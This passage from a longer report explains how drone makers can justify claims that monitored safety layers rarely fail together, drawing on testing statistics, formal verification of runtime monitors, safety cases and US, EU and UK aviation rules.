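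## How much confidence can testing, proof and argument give?

Nobody can fly enough to measure directly how often a drone's safety layers fail together, so a manufacturer needs other grounds for claiming that they rarely do. It can test the complete drone, prove that the simplest software is correct, and combine the results in an argument that outsiders can check.

### The rule of three

Suppose a drone flies for n hours without a particular failure, such as its motors stopping in the air. The drone may simply have been lucky. If the failure occurs at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in n hours is:

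P(no failures) = e^(−λn)

Statisticians usually look for the rate at which this chance falls to 5 percent. Setting e^(−λn) = 0.05 gives λn ≈ 3, which leads to the "rule of three":

95% upper bound on the failure rate ≈ 3 ÷ n

The true rate may be far below this bound, but the flights alone cannot establish that.

Amazon reported 1,070 flight hours over more than 6,300 flights during the MK30's development, an average of about ten minutes per flight. Even if a certain failure never occurred in that time, the upper bound on its rate would be 3 ÷ 1,070, or about 3 per 1,000 flight hours. If customer flights take equally long, the nearly 6,000 flights a day that Mint reports add up to about 1,000 hours, so a failure rate at the upper bound would mean about three failures a day. Prime Air's later record rules out three crashes a day, but the development flights alone could not.

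| Failure rate to demonstrate | Failure-free hours needed | Time at 1,000 fleet hours a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 per hour | 3,000 | 3 days |
| 1 in 10,000 per hour | 30,000 | 30 days |
| 1 in 1 million per hour | 3 million | 8 years |
| 1 in 10 million per hour | 30 million | 82 years |
| 1 in 1 billion per hour | 3 billion | 8,200 years |

If the failure occurs once during the test, the bound rises from 3 ÷ n to about 4.7 ÷ n, so demonstrating a failure rate of 1 in 10 million per hour would take about 130 years instead of 82.

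These figures also assume that the test flights resemble the flights the drone will make in service. A month of flights in sunny Arizona is weak evidence of how the drone will perform in Michigan snow. The figures further assume that the testers recognise every failure. If a lidar falsely reads zero for a moment in flight and nothing happens, the flight counts as a success unless someone checks the recorded data.

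### Why more testing does not close the gap

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, published in 1993 by the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli, contains the best-known argument against relying on such tests. They considered software that must fail no more than once in a billion ten-hour flights, which means it would run for about ten billion hours on average before failing. A laboratory testing ten copies at once could expect to wait about 114,000 years for the first failure, and testing 10,000 copies would only reduce the wait to about 114 years.

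A delivery drone carries no passengers, so its target failure rate may be less strict. But even one failure per 10 million hours is at the edge of the range that Butler and Finelli considered impractical to test.

Simulation can provide the hours. A company that ran 10,000 simulated drones in parallel would collect 30 million hours in about four months. However, a simulated lidar makes only the errors that engineers have programmed into it, so those hours would be good evidence about the flight software's logic but not about how a real lidar behaves in dust.

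Another approach is to fix each bug as it appears, plot how the failure rate falls, and extend the curve. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment. In one program, the chance of failure per input had fallen from 98 percent to less than 0.1 percent as programmers removed six bugs. If the trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. For the other five programs in the experiment, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

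Testing can also make redundant software look better than it is. Suppose three versions of a program each fail once in 10,000 hours, and two of them fail together once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would probably reveal no joint failures. An engineer who then assumed the versions fail independently would calculate a joint failure rate of about 3 per 100 million hours, which is more than 300 times too low.

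Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, similarly concludes that the reliability anyone can claim with scientific justification is "relatively modest". *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the international safety standard IEC 61508 also acknowledges this difficulty.

### What a software update does to the evidence

Butler and Finelli treat a program as new after a bug in it is fixed. The old version's failure-free hours no longer count directly, because the fix may have introduced another fault. A software update led to the MK30's altitude-sensor crashes, which illustrates the risk of relying on an earlier version's record.

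If a company updates its flight software every month and flies 1,000 hours a day, each version flies at most about 30,000 hours. If a version has no failures in that time, the rule of three gives an upper bound of one failure per 10,000 hours, or one every ten days across the fleet. The company could fly for decades without being able to demonstrate a lower rate for the version in use.

The earlier flights are still good evidence about motors and batteries that have not changed. Engineers may also be able to show that an update cannot affect a certain part of the software, but this is easy to get wrong, as the filter update on the Orca cargo drone showed.

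If an update changes only the main system, the monitor's flight hours keep accumulating. But an hour of normal flight only tests whether the monitor intervenes needlessly, because the main system has no failure for it to detect.

### Multiplying a failure by an imperfection

Littlewood and Rushby (2010), in *Reasoning about the Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, propose a way to get more confidence from a simple monitor. The idea came from work on Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two systems that can each shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to plausibly claim it was free of faults, so the requirement was only that it fail no more than once in 1,000 demands. The secondary system is hard-wired and simple enough that engineers might plausibly claim it has no design faults.

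Littlewood and Rushby call such a system "possibly perfect". A perfect monitor, in their sense, never fails because of a design fault, however long it operates. Their argument, applied to a drone, goes as follows:

1. An accident requires the main system to fail and the monitor to miss the failure.
2. A perfect monitor misses nothing, so an accident also requires the monitor to be imperfect.
3. To be cautious, assume that an imperfect monitor misses every failure of the main system.
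4. The monitor is either perfect or imperfect before the drone takes off. A thin cable or a patch of dust may make the main system fail, but it cannot change which of the two the monitor is. Engineers can therefore multiply the two probabilities.

P(accident) ≤ P(main system fails) × P(monitor is imperfect)

If the main system fails dangerously on one flight in 1,000, and the chance that the monitor is imperfect is 1 in 100:

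1/1,000 × 1/100 = 1/100,000

Engineers cannot multiply the failure rates of two ordinary channels to find how often both fail, because inputs that are hard for one may be hard for the other. A claim that one channel is perfect avoids this problem because it applies to every input.

The figure of 1 in 100 means that if comparable teams built 100 such monitors with the same care, about one would contain a fault. It is not the share of emergencies in which a given monitor fails. A monitor without a fault catches every failure, but if the company has the faulty one, every drone in the fleet has the same fault, and in the worst case the monitor catches nothing. At 6,000 flights a day, that would mean six accidents a day until someone grounded the fleet. The result of 1 in 100,000 is an average of these two outcomes.

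The calculation also depends on several assumptions:

- **The main system's failure rate is right.** Engineers can measure a rate of 1 in 1,000 with tests that reproduce real operation, but each update raises the question again.
- **The monitor is simple enough to be perfect.** This is plausible for a geofence. It is not plausible for a neural network that looks for wires.
- **Hardware failures are counted separately.** A perfect program cannot help if its computer loses power.
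- **Nothing defeats both layers at once.** A mistaken requirement or a shared sensor could do so.

For the last of these, Littlewood and Rushby add a separate probability, C, that a common fault makes both layers fail:

P(accident) ≤ C + (1 − C) × P(main system fails) × P(monitor is imperfect)

They suggest a value of about 1 in 100,000 for C, the recommended limit for claims about common-cause faults in British civil nuclear systems. In the drone example, that doubles the result to 1 in 50,000. If engineers then cut the probability of imperfection tenfold, to 1 in 1,000, the result would improve only to about 1 in 91,000, because C would make up most of it.

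The probability of imperfection is hard to check because it expresses an expert's judgement. Littlewood and Rushby think that thorough mathematical verification could justify a figure of 1 in 1,000 or even 1 in 10,000. In *On the reliability of Monitored Systems*, Rushby describes two very different ways experts could interpret the good record of airliner software. The development process might leave less than a one-in-a-billion chance of imperfection, or it might achieve only 1 in 10,000, with extensive testing providing the rest. Rushby writes that he does not know which is true.

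### The risk that the monitor adds

A monitor can also intervene when nothing is wrong. Littlewood and Rushby calculate the total risk per hour as follows:

Risk ≤ c₁ × (M₁ + F₁ × P₁) + c₂ × (M₂ + F₂ × P₂)

- The first half covers missed failures. F₁ is the main system's dangerous failure rate, P₁ is the probability that the monitor is imperfect at detecting such failures, and c₁ is the harm that a missed failure does.
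- The second half covers false activations. P₂ is the probability that the monitor has a fault that can trigger it needlessly, F₂ is how often it would do so if it had one, and c₂ is the harm from each false activation.
- M₁ and M₂ are the rates at which equipment shared by both layers causes a missed failure or a false activation.

Suppose that F₁ and F₂ are both 1 in 1,000 per hour, that P₁ and P₂ are both 1 in 100, and that the layers share nothing. The monitor then reduces dangerous failures from one in 1,000 hours to one in 100,000, but adds one false activation in 100,000 hours. If the fallback is to cut the motors, a false activation may do as much harm as a dangerous failure, which would make the total risk twice the risk from dangerous failures alone. If the fallback is a landing that does a thousandth of the harm, false activations add only 0.1 percent to the risk from dangerous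 failures.

Designers who try too hard to prevent false alarms can make the monitor miss real faults. In February 2005, two engines on an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because the tanks that fed them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. A fault had prevented the active fuel computer from sending commands to the pumps. A backup system should have warned the crew, but the cockpit display did not show its warnings unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suspect the designers did this to avoid false alarms.

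### Specifying a monitor precisely

To claim that a monitor is perfect, engineers need an exact statement of what it must do. They can write this in a formal language, where each statement has only one meaning, and have software generate the monitor from it.

One such language is RTLola. It treats each sensor as a stream of readings and defines the monitor's outputs as further streams that it calculates from them. Torens, Nagarajan and colleagues, in *Certification Aspects of Runtime Assurance for Urban Air Mobility*, use it for a monitor that checks the positions that aircraft broadcast over ADS-B. A broadcast can be wrong or even faked, so the monitor compares it with a second sensor's measurement of the same aircraft. It accepts the broadcast only if:

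- the two distances differ by less than a quarter of a nautical mile, or 463 metres
- the two bearings differ by less than 45 degrees, when the aircraft is more than one nautical mile away
- the two altitudes differ by less than 200 feet
- the two measurements are no more than 250 milliseconds apart.

The monitor must repeat the check every ten seconds. In RTLola, each comparison becomes a stream of true or false values, and engineers can trace it back to the written requirement it implements. The RTLola tools also calculate before the flight how much memory the monitor will need, so engineers can make sure the drone has enough.

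The numbers come from an aviation standard that allows for two aircraft closing at up to 600 knots, or about 310 metres per second. They may not suit a delivery drone. An MK30 in transit stays between 115 and 400 feet, so an altitude error of just under 200 feet could make another aircraft appear to be above the drone when both were at the same height. A monitor that implemented the rule perfectly would still accept a broadcast with that error.

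### Proving that the code matches the specification

Software that turns a specification into code can introduce errors. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (Scott, Perez and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem for Copilot, a language that NASA uses to write monitors for experimental drones and rovers. Copilot's compiler translates each monitor into C, and a second tool, CopilotVerifier, then tries to prove that the C code behaves exactly as the specification requires.

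CopilotVerifier first proves that the specification and the C program start in matching states. It then proves that if their states match before a time step and both receive the same sensor readings, they trigger the same alarms and their states still match afterwards. Together, these two results cover a flight of any length. The tool can also show that the code never crashes, for example by reading outside its memory.

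When Scott and colleagues tried the tool on Copilot's test examples, they found several errors in the compiler, which Copilot's developers have since fixed. In one case, a function that gives the sign of a number should have returned zero for an input of zero, but the C code returned one. If a drone's monitor used this function to tell climbing from descending, it would treat a drone hovering at a constant height as climbing. Ordinary tests could easily miss this error because a measured vertical speed is seldom exactly zero.

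The team built CopilotVerifier in just under a year, mostly from existing tools, so this kind of proof no longer requires a huge research project. But the tool analyses the C code in an intermediate form called LLVM bitcode, so engineers need other evidence that the final translation into instructions for the drone's processor is correct.

### What a proof leaves out

A proof that code matches a specification is no help if the specification is wrong. Littlewood and Rushby consider this the greatest danger in formal verification. They report that researchers who ran automated checks on a number of specifications written in Z, a formal language, found flaws in most of them.

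A monitor can meet its specification and still do harm. In May 1997, an American Airlines Airbus A300 stalled and rolled violently. The roll was real, but a monitor treated any roll rate above 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data. It triggered a reset that blanked the pilots' instrument displays while they were trying to recover. A drone's monitor could make the same mistake if it rejected extreme readings after the drone flipped over, as an MK27 did in 2021.

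Engineers can find some of these errors by trying to prove statements that ought to be true. Suppose a drone's monitor has this rule:

*Allow the motors to stop only if the lidar height has been below 0.5 metres for one second.*

An engineer could use a proof tool to check that the monitor never lets the motors stop while the drone is 66 metres up. The proof would fail, and the tool would produce a counterexample in which the lidar reads zero for one second at that height. The engineer might then add a second condition for stopping the motors, that the drone did not sink when the software briefly reduced its thrust. But the tool checks only the properties that someone thinks to specify, and it would find this counterexample only if its model allowed for false lidar readings.

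The proof also takes the sensor data as given. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (2026) notes that even an "ideal" monitor, one that makes the best possible estimate of risk from what it can observe, can be wrong because sensors do not fully reveal the state of the system. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) shows how an attacker on a mobile network could exploit this by making a safe situation and an unsafe one produce identical measurements.

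Zheng and colleagues argue that a verified property of a neural network gives practical assurance only when engineers connect it to the requirements of the whole system and to assumptions about the system's surroundings.

### Monitors with known error rates

Many useful monitors cannot be perfect. A monitor that compares two noisy altitude sensors will sometimes raise a false alarm even if its software has no faults, so engineers have to measure or limit its errors.

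Al-Eryani describes work by Kaczmarek, also from 2026, that treats the monitor itself as an imperfect sensor. Engineers measure how often it misses a failure, how often it raises a false alarm and how long it takes to respond, and from these figures they calculate a limit on the risk over a given period. The response time matters because a late alarm can be as useless as none. If a monitor misses 5 percent of failures and detects another 10 percent of the rest too late, it fails to help in 14.5 percent of cases:

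0.05 + 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.145

*Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) limits the chance of a false alarm over a whole flight instead of at each check. It uses a score that starts at 1 and accumulates evidence that a learned safety margin is no longer valid. As long as the margin is valid, the score does not rise on average, so a monitor that raises the alarm when the score reaches 20 has at most a 1 in 20 chance of a false alarm during the flight, however often it checks.

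The method can also require stronger evidence early on, so that a brief disturbance does not trigger the alarm:

Alarm threshold at check t = a^(K − t) ÷ α

Here α is the permitted chance of a false alarm, K is the total number of checks, and a sets how much stricter the early thresholds are. For a 61-second visit to a yard with 610 checks, an α of 0.05 and an a of 1.001 would make the threshold fall from about 37 to 20. A real failure at the start of the visit would then take longer to trigger the alarm, which is a disadvantage if the drone is most vulnerable then.

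*Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) guarantees a maximum false-alarm rate for a similar monitor, but this does not limit how often the monitor misses a real problem. The paper relies on experiments to establish the monitor's accuracy.

Guarantees about misses depend on examples of real failures. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) gives this limit:

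P(miss) ≤ δ + 1 ÷ (N + 1) + D

When engineers use example faults to set a monitor's threshold, the limit on its miss rate depends on how closely the faults in service resemble those examples. With a target miss rate of 5 percent and 99 examples, the limit is 6 percent if the real faults are like the examples. If they differ by 0.3, on a scale from 0 for no difference to 1 for no overlap, the limit rises to 36 percent. Engineers who calibrated a monitor with dusty lidars could not rely on the 6 percent figure after a software update that introduced a new kind of error.

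Monitors for robots that run on large AI models can miss their targets by a wide margin. In *RESCUE* (2026), one monitor with a target of 5 percent false alarms produced 26.5 percent. Another produced only 2.3 percent, but acting on its alarms still appeared to do more harm than good. When the robot continued after an alarm, each monitor's alarms came too late for a successful intervention in more than half of the cases where the researchers could compare the times.

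The *RESCUE* experiments also show that a detector's score can be misleading. One simple detector scored 0.979 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but its score fell to 0.637 after a correction for run length. Every failed run had lasted the full 220 steps, so a detector could score well just by recognising long runs. A drone monitor's test score could be inflated in a similar way if, for example, all the test flights with a fault took place at the same site.

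### A safety case for one hazard

A safety case combines evidence, such as test results and proofs, in a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It starts with a claim about a hazard, breaks the claim into smaller ones, and gives evidence for each.

In a drone with the improved cut-off rule, the monitor lets the motors stop only if the lidar has read less than 0.5 metres for one second and the drone did not sink when the software reduced its thrust. The company claims that **the motors wrongly stop in flight less than once in a million hours**. For a fleet that flies 1,000 hours a day, that is less than once in about 2.7 years. The design and figures are illustrative.

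| Claim | Evidence | Where it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| The main system wrongly commands a cut-off less than once in 10,000 hours | 30,000 hours of flight without such a command | An update restarts the count, or the flights included too little rain, dust or snow |
| The monitor's rule blocks every wrong cut-off | Proofs and flight tests with false lidar readings | A drone hanging from a cable does not sink, so the thrust check can mistake it for a landed drone |
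| The monitor's code follows the rule | A proof for the generated code, plus tests on the drone's own computer | The final translation or the processor introduces an error |
| No single cause misleads both the main system and the monitor | A common-mode analysis and tests that disable shared parts | The analysts overlook a shared cause, such as one software library |
| Nothing else can stop the motors | A review of the power circuits and of every command that reaches the motors | A battery fails, or a motor shuts down to protect itself |
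| The monitor seldom blocks a cut-off that the drone needs | Records of normal landings | The propellers keep turning beside a person after an unusual landing |

Suppose the company's experts put the chance that either the rule or the code is imperfect at 1 in 1,000. Littlewood and Rushby's formula then combines the first three claims:

1/10,000 × 1/1,000 = 1 in 10 million per hour

That uses only a tenth of the permitted rate, which leaves nine in 10 million for shared causes and other ways of stopping the motors. The company would need about nine years of failure-free fleet flying to demonstrate such a low rate by testing, so in practice it has to rely on analysis and expert judgement for the part of the case that covers nearly all the permitted risk.

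The first claim is easier to support. Every time the monitor blocks a wrong cut-off command, it can record the event and the drone keeps flying. The company can therefore collect its 30,000 hours in a month of normal operation, without a crash each time the main system makes this mistake. The company must still investigate each blocked command as if the drone had fallen, because one success does not prove that the monitor will always work.

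Evidence for the last claim accumulates fastest, since every flight ends with a cut-off. After one day with 6,000 normal landings and no wrongly blocked cut-off, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1 in 2,000 landings. But most of those landings are on flat pads. A drone that comes down on a sloping garage roof may keep sliding, and the monitor could then wrongly block the propeller cut-off.

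## What do aviation authorities ask for?

Regulators in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom want evidence that a delivery drone will not hurt people. They differ on whether the applicant must show that the drone's safety layers are independent or only that the drone performs well in tests.

### How delivery drones fly legally in the United States

A company that carries other people's goods for payment beyond its pilots' sight needs an air carrier certificate under Part 135 of the federal aviation regulations, which also covers charter airlines. Wing received the first one for drone delivery in 2019, and Amazon followed in 2020. The FAA's *Drone Normalization Strategy Report* (2026) counts seven drone operators with this certificate. The FAA checks the company's manuals, training, maintenance and management, but the certificate does not establish that the drone's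 design is safe.

The drone would normally need an airworthiness certificate of its own. Under section 44807 of the US transport code, the government can let a drone fly without one after considering its size, weight and speed, and how close it will fly to airports and people. Amazon operates the MK30 this way. The company also needs exemptions from rules written for aircraft with a pilot on board, such as the requirement to keep certain documents in the aircraft.

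Because the FAA decides these cases one at a time, it can demand a separate monitor from one applicant and accept flight tests from another. The FAA's *Drone Integration Concept of Operations* (2025) calls the principle behind this a "safety continuum", in which oversight becomes stricter as the risk to the public grows. This principle is reasonable for a drone without passengers, but outsiders cannot tell from it what evidence the FAA accepted about a particular monitor.

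### Certification by flying

A manufacturer can also apply for a type certificate, the FAA's approval of a design. In September 2022, Matternet's M2 became the first delivery drone to receive a standard type certificate. The FAA certified it through "durability and reliability" testing, which replaces much of the usual analysis of individual systems with flights of the complete drone.

The FAA wrote nearly identical criteria for several drones, including Flirtey's F4.5 and Wingcopter's Model 198 US. The test flights must cover all the conditions in which the drone will operate, including the worst combinations of weight, wind and temperature. Once a drone has begun the tests, the manufacturer must report all of that drone's flights, so the bad ones cannot be left out. The drone fails if it loses control, leaves its approved area, cannot complete a flight, or makes an emergency landing outside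 the operator's recovery area.

Separate tests cover failures that the manufacturer causes on purpose. The criteria for the F4.5, in the Federal Register (2022), state that "a probable failure will not result in a loss of containment or control". The manufacturer must demonstrate this by test for at least the following:

- the propulsion system
- the control link
- GPS
- flight control components with a single point of failure
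- the control station and any other ground equipment on which safe flight depends.

The criteria, as published for the Wingcopter drone (Federal Register, 2022), distinguish loss of control from loss of flight. Loss of control is an unintended departure from controlled flight. Loss of flight means the drone cannot finish its trip as planned, for instance because it hits an obstacle or comes down by parachute outside its recovery zone. A motor failure that ends in a parachute landing inside the approved area could therefore pass the probable-failure test, although a similar landing during the durability flights could count as a failure.

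These tests can show that a fallback works after a motor stops or GPS disappears, but they are weaker evidence about undetected failures. The list does not include an altitude sensor that gives a believable but false reading, so the test plan is certain to include that fault only if the manufacturer has recognised the sensor as a single point of failure. A manufacturer that wrongly believes a second sensor protects the drone might never test for this fault.

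Two other criteria are relevant to the December 2024 crashes in Pendleton, in which Amazon's software stopped the motors in the air. A manufacturer must test all software that could affect safe flight and track every change to it. It must also design the drone to guard against ending a flight inadvertently. The MK30 flies under an exemption, so these criteria did not automatically apply to it, but they describe the protection it lacked that day. The criteria do not specify how to provide that protection, and a single computer with a better landing check might satisfy them.

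### What the pilots' union wanted added

The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), a union, asked for more when the FAA wrote criteria for Wing's Hummingbird drone. According to the comments published by GovInfo, ALPA had seen reports of drones flying away after losing their control link. It wanted the FAA to test the security of the link on every model, and to require that a drone be able to end its flight safely after a critical part failed or an intruder gained access to the link. It also asked for requirements on geofencing and detect and avoid.

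The FAA replied that its criteria already covered the control link. Each drone must automatically carry out a predetermined action when it loses contact, and the manufacturer must describe that action in the flight manual. The manual must also define when the link is too weak for active control. A manufacturer that wants approval to use geofencing or detect-and-avoid must demonstrate those functions.

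The lost-link rule requires a fallback but not an independent one. If the main flight computer both detects the lost link and flies the drone home, a fault in that computer can disable the entire fallback.

### Is Part 108 in force?

Part 108, the rule that the FAA proposed in August 2025 for flights beyond the operator's sight, is not in force. On 3 December 2026, AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* reported that the White House office that reviews regulations had held the final version since 10 July. Congress gave the FAA until 7 December to issue it.

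President Trump had wanted the rule by 1 February 2026. According to FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules*, a government shutdown and a second round of public comments delayed it. Pete Meachum, chief of staff at the Department of Transportation, said in July that the department had also wanted to avoid locking operators into today's technology. He added that the published proposal was "very much what's coming", so it is a reasonable but not certain guide to the final text.

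Part 108 would replace case-by-case approvals with permits for lower-risk flights and certificates for larger fleets, heavier drones or denser areas. The proposal limits a delivery permit to 100 active drones of up to 55 pounds each, so Amazon would need a certificate for the 82-pound MK30. DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025) notes that certificate holders would have to run a safety management system, a formal process for finding and reducing risks.

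The approval of the drone itself would change more. The FAA's *Fact Sheet BVLOS* explains that manufacturers would test their drones against industry consensus standards and set operating limits for them, without needing a traditional airworthiness certificate. Autonomy Global's *The Fine Print of Part 108* describes what would replace the certificate: a manufacturer's formal declaration that its design meets standards the FAA has accepted.

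A standard such as ASTM's F3269, which defines the monitor, switch and fallback, could become important under this system. If the FAA accepted a standard that required an independent monitor, every manufacturer using that standard would have to provide one. The rule would add little if the accepted standards let manufacturers rely on flight tests alone. Its effect therefore depends largely on documents that industry committees write after the rule is final, which partly supports the description of the rule in Aviation Week's *Waypoint* as a starting point.

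### Single failures, software and testing

Autonomy Global's *White Paper Part 108 NPRM* (2025) lists software and hardware reliability among the matters a manufacturer's design must address. *New FAA Regulations*, from the training company Drone U, paraphrases the single-failure requirement more narrowly, as a rule that no single failure in power or propulsion should make the drone lose flight control. Pilot Institute's *Part 108 Explained* adds that automation should keep the drone stable through bad weather and equipment failures. These are training companies' summaries, so legal use would require the exact wording.

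If Drone U's paraphrase is accurate, the requirement would apply to a broken motor or a dead battery, but it would not clearly apply to the December 2024 crashes, in which the software shut off working motors.

Manufacturers would also have to protect their drones from unauthorised electronic interference. Crowell & Moring's *Hacker No Fly Zone* explains that this includes malware and attacks through the software supply chain. A manufacturer that met this duty by updating its monitor separately would also gain some protection against its own mistakes. But the duty concerns attacks, not faulty updates from the manufacturer like the one that caused Amazon's altitude error.

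Woolpert, a company that conducts aerial surveys, writes in *Part 108* that manufacturers would have to give the FAA test, inspection or flight data on request. The FAA could then check the argument for a monitor's independence after an accident or during an audit, but might not have examined it before the first delivery.

### Who should detect whom?

Most of the public dispute over the proposed Part 108 concerns right of way between drones and other aircraft. Nearly 3,100 people and organisations commented on the proposal (Huber, 2025, *Part 108*), and more than half of the comments addressed this issue, according to AVweb's *FAA Reopens Part 108 Comment Period on BVLOS Rule*.

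Under the proposal, a drone would have to give way to every crewed aircraft that broadcasts its position through ADS-B or a cheaper portable device. AOPA's *Proposed drone rule seeks right-of-way changes* explains that drones would have to detect and give way to non-broadcasting aircraft only in certain places, including the airspace around busy airports (Class B and Class C) and the most densely populated areas. Elsewhere, the pilot of a non-broadcasting aircraft would generally have to give way to the drone.

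AOPA objects that right of way has traditionally depended on how well each aircraft can manoeuvre, and that both sides have shared the duty to see and avoid each other. Its members would have trouble seeing a drone. From one kilometre away, a drone two metres across looks less than a quarter as wide as the full moon. At a closing speed of 90 metres per second, the pilot has about 11 seconds from that distance to notice the drone and turn.

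A joint paper hosted by AOPA (2025) gives two further reasons: the FAA has not adequately defined the portable devices, and the rule could take effect before pilots can readily buy them. The paper also calls it inconsistent to require sensors that detect non-broadcasting aircraft in Class B and C airspace but not elsewhere.

AOPA is right about the inconsistency. Nearly all aircraft in Class B and C airspace must already broadcast through ADS-B, so drones would need extra sensors where the fewest aircraft fail to broadcast. The FAA can reply that a collision there would endanger more people. Even so, a drone that relies only on broadcasts has no other way to detect an aircraft whose transmitter is missing or broken, which is more likely in the countryside.

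Amazon supports a universal requirement and also wants drones to detect birds and kites. Wing opposes a universal requirement because of the added weight and complexity. Amazon has a commercial interest in its position, since it has already paid to develop such a system and its competitors might have to catch up. The FAA's strategy report favours electronic awareness on all aircraft over pilots "looking out of plexiglass windows", a position closer to the drone industry's.

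A universal requirement would not guarantee that a drone's detection layers are independent. A camera and an ADS-B receiver use different information, but one computer may process both. The demand in the joint paper and the FAA's proposal both concern aircraft, so neither would necessarily help a drone detect a crane like the one at Tolleson.

### Other objections from operators

In *Unlocking Routine BVLOS Operations*, the drone trade body AUVSI welcomes the FAA's proposed Part 108 because the current patchwork of waivers and exemptions has limited growth. FedScoop reports that Zipline's chief executive, Keller Cliffton, said at a Commercial Drone Alliance event that investors need to know what the rules will be. However, DLA Piper (2025) reports that industry groups saw no clear way for companies with existing waivers to move to Part 108. They asked the FAA to recognise these companies'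 proven safety records instead of making them start again.

That request would give flight hours even more weight, despite their limits as evidence about rare joint failures and new software.

Industry groups also complained that Part 108 would leave little room for manual control. A "flight coordinator" would give the drone high-level commands through its automation and could not steer it directly. Companies that inspect power lines may have good reasons to want a pilot on the controls, but the loss is small for delivery drones because one person supervising 20 aircraft could seldom take over in time. The change makes an automatic monitor more important, since a coordinator facing a faulty main system could only send commands that the system accepts.

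### Risk classes in Europe

European regulators consider the flight before the drone itself. Most delivery flights fall into the "specific" category of EU drone law, and operators assess them with the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA). JARUS, an international group of aviation authorities, published version 2.5 of SORA in 2024, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) adopted it in 2025.

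The operator first works out a ground risk class from the drone's size and speed and the number of people below. It then combines this with the risk of meeting other aircraft to get a level from I to VI, called the SAIL. With each step up, the target for losing control becomes ten times stricter. The table shows the results for a drone up to three metres across that flies at up to 35 metres per second in airspace with little other traffic, before any credit for safety measures.

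| People per square kilometre | Ground risk class | SAIL | Target for loss of control | Usual check on the design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5 | 3 | II | 1 in 100 hours | Declaration |
| Under 50 | 4 | III | 1 in 1,000 hours | Declaration |
| Under 500 | 5 | IV | 1 in 10,000 hours | EASA reviews the design |
| Under 5,000 | 6 | V | 1 in 100,000 hours | EASA type certificate |
| Under 50,000 | 7 | VI | 1 in 1 million hours | EASA type certificate |

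An operator can lower the ground risk class by showing, for example, that a parachute makes an impact much less dangerous. If the parachute lowered the class for a flight over a suburb from 6 to 5, the flight would move from SAIL V to SAIL IV, and the manufacturer would need a design review instead of a type certificate.

Under SORA, manufacturers can also use flight tests as evidence for some safety objectives. By the rule of three, a manufacturer would need 30,000 hours without a loss of control to demonstrate the SAIL IV target. A large fleet could fly those hours in a month, but a small manufacturer would have to rely much more on analysis.

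### When a single failure may not let the drone escape

SORA treats containment separately, because a drone approved to fly over fields may be able to reach a city. The operator must consider the people and crowds in an adjacent area, which extends as far as the drone could fly in three minutes and at least five kilometres. At 30 metres per second:

Adjacent distance = 30 × 180 = 5,400 metres

The approved operational volume is surrounded by a ground risk buffer, where a drone that leaves the volume should come down. A common starting point is to make the buffer as wide as the drone's height above the ground. That is too narrow for a fast drone. An MK30 that lost power while cruising at 66 metres would travel about 110 metres horizontally before it hit the ground.

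The operator then finds the required level of containment, which is low, medium or high. The level rises with the number of people nearby and falls if the SAIL already requires a more reliable drone.

At the low level, no probable failure may take the drone out of its operational volume. "Probable" means engineers expect the failure at least once in the life of the system. A rarer fault, such as an autopilot that freezes while commanding full speed, could still take the drone outside that volume.

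At the medium and high levels, no single failure of the drone or of any outside system supporting it, however rare, may take the drone beyond the buffer. If a software error could do so directly, the developer must follow a standard the authority accepts.

Most drones have one autopilot that could, in principle, fly them anywhere. To meet the stricter rule, the manufacturer needs something outside the autopilot that can end the flight. EASA's published method for light drones, MOC Light-UAS.2511, uses a flight-termination system, which might cut the motors or open a parachute. The manufacturer must show that no single failure can both send the drone out of its volume and disable the termination system. It may use another design, such as two flight computers that check each other, but must show the same thing.

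This is the clearest official demand for an independent safety layer on a light drone. The layer also benefits the manufacturer. Because an autopilot error alone can no longer carry the drone beyond the buffer, the autopilot can contain learned components without meeting the strictest software standards for containment.

The containment rule only requires the drone to stay within the buffer, though. If a false altitude reading stops a drone's motors over its own launch pad, the drone can crash without breaking the rule, because it never leaves its volume. Someone standing below has to rely on the SAIL requirements, a parachute or the operator's control of the ground area.

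### The United Kingdom

The UK Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) introduced its own version of SORA 2.5 in April 2025. Operators calculate a SAIL and a containment level in much the same way as in the EU, and the requirements for the higher containment levels also address single failures. The CAA can rely on private assessors it has approved to examine a drone's technical evidence.

The Phoenix Wings Orca fell in Coventry a month before the change, so its operator was approved under the older British system. The new containment rules would not obviously have prevented the accident, because the drone fell instead of flying away. An assessor checking the operator's claim about ground risk would have found the weakness in the parachute monitor only by asking whether the parachute still worked when the software was disarmed in flight.

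### Rules for learned components

None of these authorities has a finished set of rules for a delivery drone's neural networks. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) separates "learned" systems, which stop changing before they enter service, from "learning" systems, which keep changing in use. It proposes starting with low-risk uses and gaining experience. The roadmap is a plan for developing methods and does not give manufacturers requirements to meet.

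EASA has gone further. In November 2025 it published NPA 2025-07, a proposal for detailed guidance on the trustworthiness of AI in aviation, partly to bring the requirements of the EU's AI Act into aviation rules. The proposal builds on a 2024 concept paper. Under what EASA calls "learning assurance", the developer must define the conditions in which a learned component is meant to work, show that the training data cover them, and verify both the trained model and the program that runs it on the aircraft.

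According to the 2024 paper, when nobody can fully explain or verify a network, the developer may also need an additional layer of protection against the remaining risk, such as a monitor on the network's output and a conventional backup. EASA thus treats run-time monitoring as a way to compensate for incomplete evidence about the network, as does ASTM's standard.

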